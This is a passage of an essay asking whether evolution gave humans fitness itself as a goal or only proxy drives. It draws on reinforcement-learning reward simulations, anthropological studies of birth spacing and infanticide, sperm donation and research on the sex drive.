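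This also explains why animals have desires and not just fixed responses. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an individual who faces something like a row of slot machines with unknown odds. If the individual values each result by the offspring it can be expected to yield, it can use a simple rule of thumb to adapt quickly to odds that no ancestor ever met, without any beliefs about probabilities. The learner in my fruit example would have done much better with such a utility function, because it could have judged a fruit by how nourishing each meal felt rather than by one uncertain birth a year.

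Robson also shows the converse, that any rule that gives the best result for every set of odds must have this utility function implicit in its choices. This is a claim about as-if maximization, so an animal could satisfy it while feeling only hunger. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different when those ideas are included. The models show what a good design would be under their assumptions, but not that selection found it.

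In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) conclude that which goals serve an agent best depends on how well it understands the world. An agent that fully understood the world's causal and statistical structure would do strictly better with the single aim of maximizing its expected number of descendants. Agents without that understanding do better if they also value intermediate things like eating and having sex. Singh, Lewis and colleagues quote this conclusion in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Samuelson and Swinkels' leading example is that people's desires often depend on tempting options they don't choose. This looks irrational, and they study why evolution might still arrive at it as the best available design.

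Satisfaction may also work indirectly. Rayo and Gary Becker modelled happiness as a measuring instrument that compares a person's success with a moving benchmark, such as their own past or their neighbours' success. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, start from the finding that people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. In their model, it helps if utility adjusts to past experience, but a person who anticipated the adjustment would have distorted incentives when choosing between now and later. Separating the utility that guides choices from the utility that people experience reduces this conflict. If they are right, a drive can serve its function partly because the person who has it overestimates how much they will enjoy satisfying it.

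### Evolved rewards in simulations

Computer scientists can test some of this directly, because they can give an artificial agent one thing to learn from and score it on another. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated this reward from fitness, a score that the agent never sees. They define the best reward as

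r* = the reward r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, F(h) is the fitness score of that life, and E is the average over many such lives. A reward that copies fitness is one of the candidates, so r* can't do worse than that. The experiments tested whether any other reward does better.

In one experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up only when it eats. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 different rewards, and every one that did better than the best reward that simply copied fitness included a penalty for being thirsty. The penalty had to be the right size, because when avoiding thirst was too rewarding, the agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little. The best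 reward produced agents that went back and forth between food and water, with a drive to avoid thirst even though drinking didn't count towards their fitness.

Another experiment, which Singh and colleagues extended in their later paper, put the food in two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did during those 10,000 steps could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes throughout their youth and had already learned to open them when food appeared, whereas agents whose reward copied fitness had to start learning then.

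The largest difference came from a bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors, which the bird could see only by going there. The bird planned its moves using a model of its surroundings that didn't record where it had just looked.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (a copy of fitness) | 1.1 |
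| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus doing things it has not done recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that received no reward. Its model led it to expect worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. The best reward weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating.

In these experiments, the best rewards reflect what stays the same across environments, such as the fact that food is in boxes, and the agent learns what varies, such as which corners the boxes are in. Rayo and Robson describe the same division between inherited and local information. But the experimenters chose which features a reward could include and searched through the combinations, so the results show that such rewards would be useful, but not that a population would evolve them.

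*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) comes closer to natural selection by letting rewards evolve through simulated births and deaths. When food was too plentiful, the rewards stopped evolving. When food was sparser or moved from time to time, the rewards for movement became smaller. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. The first result fits the information argument, since selection can shape a taste only while the taste affects who survives.

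The simulations also show that a drive for something nearer than fitness need not be a drive to perform an act. The thirst penalty depends on the state of the agent's body, and the agent learns whatever route to the water will end it. The bird's novelty reward is tied to acts, since the bird receives it for doing what it hasn't done lately, whatever the result. Both kinds of reward helped the agents that had them. The case for proxy drives therefore supports motives that respond to things an animal can detect in time, but it gives no reason to expect more act-directed drives than outcome-directed ones.

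### When a direct fitness goal would do better

If proxy drives make up for ignorance and limited foresight, a creature with enough knowledge and foresight shouldn't need them. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this with the bird and the worms in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. This time the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. In this maze, the bird sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to see that a path leads to a meal.

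A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, and no reward helped it. The extra reward for novelty helped a great deal when the bird could plan a little way ahead, at some depths as much as planning two steps further. The advantage disappeared when the bird could plan eight steps ahead. A bird that could foresee every meal did as well as possible by caring only about meals.

They then hid the worms again and compared the bird with the best reward to one that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan accordingly. The bird with the better memory ate 0.115 worms per step, and the other ate 0.075. A good drive made up for much of the weaker bird's limitation, but not all of it.

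There is a real case that a capable enough reasoner would do better with a direct goal. One participant in the forum discussion *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?* argues that instincts are only heuristics, so in a complicated enough environment a sufficiently smart agent reasoning from scratch should do better. The participant suggests that evolution, left undisturbed for long enough, might rework our basic desires until it produced a pure maximizer of inclusive fitness. My fruit example supports part of this, because the learner overtakes the cue-follower once sweetness stops being a good guide.

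Another participant wonders whether thinking would help, since in a fixed environment people with the right instincts might outcompete those who spent their time working out the same answer. That seems right, and it suggests that a direct goal would do best where conditions change too fast for selection to update the cues but a mind can still predict what its acts will lead to. For the bird, the relevant future was eight steps long. Grandchildren are decades away, and a person who aimed at them would have to predict illnesses, marriages and harvests along the way. That person would also still need reflexes such as blinking, which must happen faster than reasoning allows.

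The goal would also have to be the right one. An obvious candidate is to have as many offspring of one's own as possible, but this goes wrong when relatives deal with each other. Alger and Lehmann (2023), in *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, model agents that care about fitness directly, which sets the information problem aside. Each agent values an option at

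(1 − κ) × (own fitness given what the partner does) + κ × (own fitness if the partner did the same)

The second term is named after Kant, who held that one should act only in ways one could want everyone to act. When the agents can't see each other's preferences, κ tends to evolve towards their relatedness. Selection therefore moves brothers away from caring only about their own offspring. When the agents can see each other's preferences, κ evolves to other values, which depend on the population's structure and on whether the agents can treat different partners differently. A creature that wanted to maximize its fitness would need to know which of these situations it was in.

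Even if the right goal would be an improvement, selection might never reach it. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare an evolving lineage to a ship that can never go into dry dock, so the crew has to replace it plank by plank while keeping it afloat. A new design has to come from small changes to the old one, and if the necessary mutations never occur, selection can miss a solution that an engineer would find obvious. If an animal couldn't yet predict what would lead to descendants, a slight desire for them might do nothing useful, or might distract it from its hunger.

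If a creature did evolve with fitness as its only goal, it might eat, sleep and make friends much as people do, but only as a means to having descendants and helping its relatives have them. Its behaviour would show the difference once it learned that it could no longer affect either, because it would then have no reason to eat, sleep or make friends.

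## Whether people have ever acted as fitness maximizers

In the 1970s and 1980s, some biologists and anthropologists proposed that people behave much as if fitness were their only goal. They rarely claimed that people consciously pursue fitness. They predicted that people's choices about work, marriage and children would tend to leave them with more descendants and surviving relatives than their other options would, even in conditions their ancestors never faced. If they were right, humans would have fitness as a goal at least in the as-if sense, and part of the premise behind the comparison between constraints and goals would be true.

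### Darwinian anthropology and its critics

In *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics*, the biologist Richard Alexander described culture as the outcome of everyone who has ever lived acting to maximize their inclusive fitness. On this view, how people treat someone depends on how doing so will affect their own children and other relatives, how that person will respond, and how onlookers will treat them afterwards. Alexander knew that people don't describe their motives this way. He argued that evolution has disposed them to reject such goals whenever they consciously consider them, but still to behave as if they had them.

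In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, Alexander explained that a person might seek only status, which goes with power, which goes with wealth, which goes with the means to raise children. Such a person might vehemently deny caring about reproduction. Denials are therefore useless as evidence, and the theory has to rest on what people do. The anthropologist William Irons reported that richer men had more children among the Yomut, a Turkmen people of northern Iran, so a man who worked to get rich was in effect working towards descendants. Laura Betzig collected records of powerful men and their many wives. Paul Turke argued that conscious planning is flexible enough to keep people's behaviour close to what fitness requires, even in new surroundings.

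The anthropologist Donald Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that fitness maximizing is "instantiated nowhere, neither in the design nor in the designer". He compared a mind whose basic rule was to rear as many offspring as possible to a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". A program like that couldn't choose a move. Tooby and Cosmides developed the criticism in the same year, and their argument goes roughly like this:

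1. People get their genes at conception, and past selection shaped those genes without any information about the conditions the person will meet.
2. So the effect of an act on someone's fitness today can't explain why that person is disposed to perform it.
3. Since nobody can detect an act's effect on fitness when choosing, people follow cues that went with fitness in the past, whether or not those cues lead to it now.

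Tooby and Cosmides give the example of the kibbutz, an Israeli commune where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. As adults, these children showed little sexual interest in each other. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a rule that treats early companions as kin, which they nearly always were in ancestral conditions. A researcher who assumed that people maximize their fitness now would have to find some advantage in avoiding a healthy, unrelated neighbour. They could always invent one, for example that strangers are easier to deceive and so make more manageable spouses.

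Tooby and Cosmides also make the stronger claim that an all-purpose fitness maximizer could not exist even in principle. It would have to decide well in every possible environment, but no cue could guide it, because a cue that signals success in one environment could signal failure in another. This argument does not quite address Turke's proposal, which required planning to work only in the range of conditions that people actually meet. Someone who understood those conditions well could aim at having grandchildren.

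The objection about what a person can detect is stronger, although the other side had largely accepted it. Irons had already written that evolution produced a "conscious striving for intermediate goals", such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction. Both sides also agreed that the function of human motives is to promote inclusive fitness. If "goal" means function in this sense, people still have fitness as a goal today.

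Researchers still disputed whether people behave as fitness maximizers would. Symons had a good example of people working hard for something that probably left them with fewer descendants. The Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis, and about half of the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods had more trouble finding wives.

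### The behavioural ecologists' reply

The researchers who continued the work of Alexander and Irons called themselves human behavioural ecologists. One of them, Eric Alden Smith, answered in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior* (2002) that the critics had mistaken a method for a theory of the mind. Behavioural ecologists make what the biologist Alan Grafen called the phenotypic gambit. They ignore how genes, culture and thought produce a behaviour, work out what would be best for fitness in given conditions, and check whether people do it. A rule such as "in a poor year, wait longer before the next child" describes a pattern without specifying what produces it. Smith compares this to the way behavioural ecologists leave out physiology, which nobody takes as a denial that people have hormones.

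That is a fair answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it also means that even repeated successful predictions would not show that anyone wanted fitness. The gambit can also fail. Birch calls it "an opening bet" and distinguishes using adaptation as a guide to research from believing that organisms come close to the best available behaviour. Behavioural ecologists do tend to believe this of humans, since according to Smith they generally expect maladaptive behaviour to be the exception.

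The human population grew from about five million to five billion in the ten thousand years before 1990, but that growth doesn't settle whether people act as fitness maximizers. Tooby and Cosmides point out that better farming and medicine could account for all of it, while most other things people do have stopped helping reproduction or begun to hinder it. Counting everyone's children combines the effects of every motive, so a useful test has to take one kind of decision and compare what people choose with the alternatives.

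### Birth spacing among the !Kung

The best-known test concerns the !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari whose women typically gave birth about four years apart. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly suggested in 1978 that this spacing maximized the women's fitness, even though most could have had children much faster. !Kung women walked long distances to gather nuts and carried them home along with any child too young to keep up. A woman with two small children would have to carry both or bring back less food.

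Invented numbers show how a long interval could win. Suppose a woman can bear children for 24 years.

| Years between births | Births | Chance that each child survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.80 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 |

In 1986 Blurton Jones tested the idea that !Kung women who wait four years between births end up with more living children than those who wait two, despite having half as many births. He used reproductive histories that the demographer Nancy Howell had collected. Children born after short intervals died more often, and the interval that yielded the most survivors was about four years, close to the women's actual spacing.

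Later studies cast doubt on this striking result. In 1988 Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending reexamined !Kung reproductive histories and found no sign that an intermediate number of births was best. Women who gave birth more often tended to have more surviving children. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado also did not find the predicted pattern among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay.

These failures aren't decisive either, because, as Smith explains, differences between women can hide the trade-off. Suppose some women in the example have more food and help, so that their children survive with probability 0.75 at three-year intervals and 0.90 at four-year intervals. They do best with three-year intervals, which give them 6 surviving children rather than 5.4. A researcher who compared them with the other women, who wait four years and have 4.8 surviving children, would conclude that short intervals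 are better for everyone. But if the other women switched to three-year intervals, they would have only 4.4. The ornithologist David Lack avoided this problem in birds by adding eggs to nests and removing them, but nobody can run such an experiment on people.

It remains uncertain whether !Kung women spaced births in the way that left them the most children. Even a perfect match between their birth intervals and the optimum would be evidence only that they acted as if they were maximizing fitness. Nursing a child for several years suppresses ovulation, and a woman who carries heavy loads on a lean diet conceives less easily, so her body could produce the four-year interval without her planning it. A woman who did plan it might only have wanted to avoid carrying two children at once.

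### Grandchildren in Albuquerque and Sweden

Small families in rich countries were harder for behavioural ecologists to explain. One proposed explanation was that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. If they have two children instead of four, each child gets more schooling and money, and might later have a larger family. But a couple with two children will have more grandchildren than a couple with four only if each of the two has, on average, more than twice as many children as each of the four.

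Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested this explanation by interviewing 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. Men from large families did have less education and lower incomes, as the explanation predicted. But they didn't have correspondingly fewer children, and there was no family size beyond which more children meant fewer grandchildren. Smith, himself a behavioural ecologist, cites the study in support of the rival view that men still pursue status and wealth in ways that once led to children but no longer do.

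Having few children does not seem to lead to more descendants even when researchers look beyond two generations. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed the descendants of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 as far as their great-grandchildren. People who had few children had descendants with better school marks, more university education and higher incomes. This advantage lasted through all four generations and was largest for families that were already well off. But those descendants did not have more children, and the number of children someone had in the first generation strongly predicted how many descendants they had by the fourth.

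A defender could look even further ahead and cite James Boone and Karen Kessler, who have argued that high status is an advantage in rare disasters such as famines, when the poor die and the rich survive. Sweden had no such disaster in the twentieth century, so the Swedish records can't rule this out. But their argument is that behaviour is adaptive over centuries that include catastrophes, while the Darwinian anthropologists predicted that behaviour would suit people's current conditions. By that standard, the parents in both studies were far from maximizing their fitness.

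The evidence that people act as if they were maximizing fitness is therefore mixed. Some poorer societies fit the claim, such as the Yomut, among whom wealth is linked to number of children. Others, such as the !Kung, are disputed. The rich societies in these two studies clearly do not fit. Behaviour may well have matched fitness better in the past than it does now, and the comparison between constraints and goals could draw on this. But such a match can end without anyone giving up a goal, as with the hatchling turtles.

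### Infanticide among foragers

Sotala argues that people limited their families even before contraception, citing evidence that foragers have long practiced infanticide. The Ache killed about a fifth of their children. Ayoreo women in Bolivia often had several brief affairs before settling into a lasting union, and they often buried babies from those affairs immediately after birth. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births, or 38%, during their fieldwork among the Ayoreo.

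Even killing one's own baby can be consistent with a concern for fitness. Suppose a newborn has a 0.2 chance of surviving, and caring for it would reduce an older child's chance from 0.8 to 0.5. The mother can expect 0.7 surviving children if she tries to raise both, and 0.8 if she gives up the newborn. Giving up the newborn will probably also let her have another baby sooner. Ayoreo practice partly fits this logic. Infanticide was most common among young mothers, who often had no reliable partner and had many fertile years left, and became rarer as women got older and had fewer chances to replace a child.

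Other customs fit the idea of fitness maximization less well. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed each family at most three children, regardless of how many the couple could provide for. The anthropologist Charles Wagley found that they kept to this limit even while introduced diseases were reducing their population to a small fraction of its earlier size. It's hard to see how following the rule in those years could have served a couple's fitness.

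Infanticide thus sometimes raised the parents' fitness and sometimes lowered it, and in neither case does it show what they wanted. An Ayoreo woman who buried a baby might have been thinking about her next child, hunger, or the man she hoped to marry. The evidence does support Sotala's more modest point that foragers already weighed children against safety, food and their own survival. A couple who now decide to stop at two are therefore not the first people to put something else ahead of another child.

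### Sperm donation and Soares's replacement

Offering someone a new and easy way to reach a goal helps show whether they represent that goal. Sperm donation is close to an ideal test. A man can father children in an afternoon, and other people will feed and educate them. If he wanted as many genetic descendants as possible, he should be willing to pay a great deal to donate. In practice, sperm banks advertise for donors and often pay them, and most men have never crossed town to visit a clinic. People go to much more trouble for things they do want. Some Efe, for example, spent eleven hours walking and working for half a day's tobacco.

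Sperm banks reject many applicants and limit how many families may use one donor, so the small number of donors makes men seem more indifferent to having descendants than they are. But if men were trying to maximize their fitness, one would expect long queues and bribes to get accepted. Egg donation is weaker evidence, because it requires weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation, which a woman might refuse even if she wanted descendants quite strongly.

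Ignorance can't explain the pattern, since men know what sperm does. It can't explain family size either. Symons observes that most people choose to have far fewer children than they could, even though they know from some couples much like themselves that very large families are possible. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family for years. Tooby and Cosmides note with some amusement that hardly anyone outside the community showed interest in learning how they did it.

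If people have the goal unconsciously, as Alexander's theory suggests, it should still influence their choices, as unreported goals do in rats. If a hidden desire for descendants has no effect on whether people donate, and little effect on whether they have a fourth child, it barely functions as a goal. It might operate only through older means such as courtship and status, but then it is hard to distinguish from separate desires for those things.

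Soares uses thought experiments to test whether people aim to maximize their fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating module that does the same job for your fitness, but better. The offer includes an adjustment to cancel any loss of attractiveness from losing your taste for art. In a more extreme version, you die now, and your atoms are used to make an entity that does nothing but maximize the inclusive fitness of your genes. Someone whose only goal was fitness should find this an excellent offer, but most people find it horrifying.

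Fear of death alone doesn't seem to explain the horror, because Soares says he would gladly accept replacement by something that pursued his own considered values equally well, and parents sometimes die to save a child. The purpose of the replacement therefore matters. If people would really choose as they expect to, the thought experiment rules out fitness as anyone's overriding goal, but not as one goal among several. Someone who loved both music and descendants would also refuse to give up everything else for descendants alone.

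### Rulers, lineages and donors

Some people have pursued descendants much more energetically. A French visitor, Dominique Busnot, reported that the Moroccan sultan Moulay Ismail had 1,171 children by 1704. The biologists Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer later simulated the sultan's reign and concluded that the figure was possible if he had sex roughly once a day or a little more for 32 years. Betzig surveyed 104 societies and found that the most despotic rulers tended to have the largest harems. An observer who assumed that such men wanted as many children as possible would have predicted their behaviour quite well.

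The observer would have done about equally well by supposing that they wanted sex, prestige and an heir. Only cases where the motives would lead to different choices can separate these explanations. The Ottoman sultan Murad III also had a large harem, and at his death in 1595 he left twenty sons. His successor had the other nineteen killed, as dynastic custom allowed. Murad had killed his own brothers when he took the throne, so he must have expected something similar, yet he left the custom in place. He seems to have wanted one son on a secure throne more than twenty sons with families, though this isn't conclusive, because a civil war might have killed even more of the family.

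In much of China, people believed that the dead depended on offerings from their male descendants, so dying without a son was a disaster. This belief gave people a real desire about the distant future and led them to have children. But they didn't count descendants the way a geneticist would. A son's son and a daughter's son each carry about a quarter of a man's genes, yet normally only the son's son continued the line. A man without sons could adopt one, preferably from among his male relatives, and in Japan households often adopted an unrelated adult as heir. If the goal had been genetic descendants, an unrelated heir would not have helped. People accepted such heirs because they wanted the household and its rites to continue.

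Ancient rabbis held that two children were enough to fulfil the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply", even though its wording sounds more like maximization. The school of Shammai required two sons, and the school of Hillel required a son and a daughter. Later authorities encouraged people to have more, but the duty itself did not require having as many as possible. The Hutterites' large families came partly from a religious rule against birth control, which is a constraint rather than a goal. That rule led to more children than most people's desire for children ever has.

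The closest modern case may be Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children. He said he wanted to help women who could not otherwise have a child. If he was wrong about himself and really wanted as many genetic children as possible, he would have had a represented goal that matched his reproductive success very closely, and he would have pursued it by means that no ancestor had.

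Even that would not have been a desire for inclusive fitness. Hamilton's weighting counts a full brother's child half as much as one's own, so persuading a brother to father 100 children by sperm donation would be worth as much as fathering 50 more oneself. Someone who wanted inclusive fitness would recruit his brothers and pay for his cousins' fertility treatment. He would also be dismayed if a rival design spread faster, however many grandchildren he had, because fitness is relative. Neither the sultans nor the founders of lineages seem to have reasoned like this. Most people favour close relatives over distant ones, but affection for the people they grew up with explains that well enough.

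About a hundred billion people have lived, and some of them may have wanted descendants above everything else. Since 1964, a few biologists could also have adopted inclusive fitness as a personal aim. Such people would show that a human mind can represent the goal, as it can many other goals, but not that humans in general had it and then lost it. In many periods and places, large numbers of people have wanted children to raise or an heir to continue the family, usually in limited numbers and always alongside other things. If premise 1a means only that people have had this desire for children, it is true. But a low birth rate doesn't show that they have lost the desire, because a couple who want two children and have two have got what they wanted.

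## Whether the sex drive aims at an act or an outcome

If low birth rates don't show that people have lost a goal, the comparison between constraints and goals needs another motive to set beside the aversion to incest. The objector says that the desire for sex aims only at an act. That claim takes away the comparison's main example of a goal, but a defender could reply that constraints concern acts too, so the survival of the sex drive is evidence for constraints. Whether that reply works depends on what the sex drive aims at and how it differs from a constraint.

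### Fishing, dinner and fish on the menu

Offering someone the outcome without the act helps show which of the two a drive aims at. If you bring a trout to a man who is fishing only to get dinner, he will stop, but a man who loves fishing will still want to fish.

A constraint only rules options out. A vegetarian in a seafood restaurant rules out most of the dishes, then chooses among the rest by taste and price, like everyone else.

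These motives correspond to different rules for choosing among options. Let U be how well an option serves the person's other aims, and let w be the strength of the drive:

- Act-directed drive: choose the option with the highest U + w × (how much of the act it contains).
- Outcome-directed drive: choose the option with the highest U + w × (how likely it makes the result).
- Constraint: choose the option with the highest U among those that do not contain the act.

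The last rule has no w, so no gain in U can outweigh a violation. Real constraints are rarely that strict. Most people who can't bring themselves to touch a beetle would touch one to save a life.

The rule for act-directed drives is ambiguous, because "how much of the act" could mean only what the person does now or could include everything the option makes possible later. A fisherman following the narrow reading goes to the nearest pond, while one following the wide reading may work overtime for a year to buy a boat and not fish at all until he has it. The second fisherman still wants the act, but he behaves the same way as someone who wants a state of affairs, a life with a lot of fishing in it. Act-directed drives therefore become hard to distinguish from outcome-directed ones once a creature can plan.

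People plan for sex. They lose weight, learn to dance, move to cities with more single people, and court one person for months. Someone who does these things to have sex is treating it as an outcome to bring about by whatever means work. Yet the same person may try to avoid having a child. The sex drive thus looks outcome-directed in relation to the steps people take to have sex, but it looks directed at the act itself once we consider the children who may result.

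Describing sex as an act also leaves out the other person. *Human Sexual Development in the Somatic and Psychosexual Context*, a 2026 review, recounts Freud's view that sexual interest shifts in adolescence from one's own body to behaviour with a partner. Freud's theory is poor evidence about what causes this shift, but the description fits common experience. Someone in love with a colleague would not regard a night with a stranger as the same as one with the colleague. They may also want the colleague to want them back, and what the colleague wants is not an act.

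So the claim that the sex drive aims at an act is too simple. The objector needs only the narrower claim that people want sex whether or not it leads to a child.

### What the desire for sex depends on

If people wanted sex only as a way to have children, they would have to want children first, and they should lose interest once conception became impossible. If they had learned to like sex by having it, the desire should come after the experience.

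Sexual desire usually comes before sexual activity. *Sexual Orientation Identity Development Milestones Among Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual, and Queer People* (Hall, Dawes and Plocek, 2021) reviewed 30 American studies of when people reached various points in their sexual development. The average age was 12.7 for becoming aware of same-sex attraction and 18.1 for sexual activity. The ages varied a good deal between studies, so the gap of about five years is rough, but attraction came first in almost every sequence the studies reported.

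The timing of the sex drive follows the hormones of puberty. *Transgender children and young people* describes sexual feelings beginning between the ages of 9 and 13, when the testes and ovaries start to release small amounts of sex hormones. About two years later they release much more, and desire becomes much more intense. Li and Hines (2016), in *In Search of Emerging Same-Sex Sexuality*, also date the first romantic or sexual attractions from about age ten, and presume that these are milder and more fleeting than later ones. Partial support comes from a rare condition in which men lack the hormonal signal that starts puberty. According to *Hypogonadism and Cryptorchidism*, their low testosterone leads to absent or incomplete puberty and reduced libido.

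The desire for sex also varies separately from the desire for a child. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, asked 337 students and 853 people online how often they had various desires. Men and women differed in how often they wanted a baby, and this difference was distinct from any difference in their general desire for sex. *Ga ga for goo goo* (2011), a news release from the researchers' university, adds that women wanted a child more often than sex, and men the reverse. It would be odd for the order to differ between the sexes if the two were really the same desire.

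Sterilization comes closest to a direct test, because people who have been sterilized know that sex will no longer give them a child. *Various dimensions of sexual self‐concept in middle‐aged men after vasectomy* (Schmalbrock, Nöckel and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,140 Bavarian men of about fifty. Half had had a vasectomy, on average more than eight years earlier, and the researchers matched each with a similar man who had not. Of the men with a vasectomy, 77.9% had sex with a partner at least once a month, compared with 67.5% of the others. The men with a vasectomy were also more likely to call sex important (75.1% against 68.6%).

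These differences are small, and they don't show that vasectomies increase desire. The researchers matched the men on things like children, education and the length of their relationships, but not on how much they had wanted sex beforehand, and men who have a lot of sex have the most to gain from a vasectomy. A study that follows the same people over time is less open to this problem. In one such study of 4,576 women, 80% reported no consistent change in sexual interest after tubal sterilization, and among the rest an increase was ten times as common as a decrease. Relief from worry about pregnancy would explain the increase.

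*Comparison of various aspects of women's lives* gives weak evidence that the sex drive aims at having children. It found sexual dysfunction in about half of the women who had had their tubes tied, 27.4% of infertile women, and 8.5% of women who relied on condoms. But the women who relied on condoms didn't expect sex to give them a child either, so something else must explain most of the difference, such as the operation itself, regret, or other ways in which the groups differed. The paper suggests that the operation may sometimes cause a syndrome that lowers libido, and notes that other studies disagree about sterilization's effects.

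The same paper describes infertile couples who come to treat sex as a clinical tool for certain days of the month instead of an act of love. These couples badly want a child and have sex to conceive one. If sexual desire were fundamentally a desire for children, sex should be especially appealing to them, but many seem to find it a chore.

Habit alone doesn't explain sex after sterilization, because habits require past rewards and people feel attraction before they have ever had sex with a partner. Overtrained rats that keep pressing a lever for food they no longer like, by contrast, were rewarded for pressing it. Masturbation might teach people that certain sensations are pleasant, but it wouldn't explain their attraction to a particular person.

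### How a hormone could install a desire

The AI researcher Beren Millidge finds it remarkable that evolution can produce sexual desire so reliably. By puberty, a child's brain has spent ten years learning from experiences that the genes could not control. Most children have no clear idea what sex is, yet within a few years nearly all of them want it, usually with someone of the opposite sex and often with a particular person. If they learned this desire from reward, teenagers would have to have sex and find it rewarding before they gradually came to seek it out. Millidge adds that people often still want sex after a bad first experience, although severe abuse can have lasting effects.

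Millidge compares this to what AI researchers call the pointers problem, the difficulty of making a system value something in the world when its designers can't know how the system will represent it. Genes can't contain a description of a particular boy in someone's maths class, yet that person can come to desire him.

Hormones seem to be a very crude signal, because they spread through the blood and reach much of the brain at once. They can't rewire one precise set of connections and leave the neighbouring ones alone. Millidge concludes that the sex drive must be fairly simple. He also points out that people evolved a strong desire for sex but very little innate ability to get it, so they have to learn the skills by trial and error.

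The lack of inborn skill is good evidence that the drive contains much less information than the behaviour it leads to. The argument from hormones is weaker, because testosterone might activate elaborate circuits that the genes built long before puberty. In that case, the simplicity of the signal would be little evidence that the drive is simple.

*Neuroscience of human sexual attraction triggers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what such circuits might be. The brainstem may have inborn detectors for certain bodily features, much as it seems to have for snakes and spiders. Or the brain may briefly simulate what it would feel like to have the other person's body, and get information about size and shape from that. These are informed guesses, since the essay was written quickly and without a thorough study of earlier work. But they show that genes could make one person attractive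 to another without installing a concept of sex, let alone one of reproduction.

Readers raised several objections to Millidge's account. One suggested that imitation could partly explain sexual desire, since children see sex and romance in stories long before they try either. That must be partly true, because culture affects what people do and find attractive. But imitation doesn't easily explain the attractions of the people Hall and colleagues studied, most of whom presumably grew up on stories about men and women falling in love and were attracted to their own sex anyway. Another reader knew people who reported having a sex drive at age five, so the switch at puberty may be less sudden for some people than Millidge assumes.

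A third reader argued that ordinary learning could turn a simple built-in reward into a complicated set of desires. Millidge largely agreed, claiming that something at puberty changes what the brain finds rewarding and that learning then builds on that change. This seems the most plausible version of the account, and it fits the simulations in which selection supplies a reward and the agent works out how to get it.

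The remaining objection is that sexuality is a poor example of evolution producing what it selected for, because it is an imperfect proxy for fitness. Millidge counts it as a success because people still want sex, while the critic counts it as a failure because sex no longer reliably leads to children. They disagree about what counts as success, but neither thinks puberty gives people a desire for descendants.

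### Wanting a child and caring for one

Sotala points out that the desire for sex was never enough to produce surviving children, and lists two other desires that help, the desire to have children and the desire to protect and look after children, including other people's. People can easily act on one of these desires without acting on all three. Couples on the pill have sex without wanting a child, patients at a fertility clinic may conceive without having sex, and adoptive parents look after a child neither of them conceived.

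The desire for a child can be strong and can begin early. *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues, 2011) found that Finns of both sexes reported having felt an intense longing for a child of their own. In *Threat of biographical disruption*, a study of people who had had cancer, 60% of the women and 54% of the men agreed that they had wanted to be a parent for as long as they could remember. Few people would say the same about wanting sex. Memory is unreliable, though, and a threat to one's fertility may well colour it.

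Brase and Brase considered three explanations for this longing, popularly known as "baby fever". People might want babies because society teaches them that they should. They might have an urge to look after any baby they see, which leads them to want one of their own. Or the longing might be an adaptation, an emotional signal that this could be a good time to have a child. The best predictors of the longing were pleasant contact with babies, unpleasant contact such as tantrums and dirty nappies, and how much children would limit a person's career, money and social life. In *Ga ga for goo goo*, Gary Brase says that the first two explanations got little support.

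I would not dismiss the second so quickly.

Holding and cuddling babies was one of the things that made people want their own, as one would expect if an urge to nurture babies extended to wanting one. In *Think about it all the time*, Rotkirch (2026) also describes an American experiment in which pictures of happy parents made young adults long for a baby, largely by arousing empathy.

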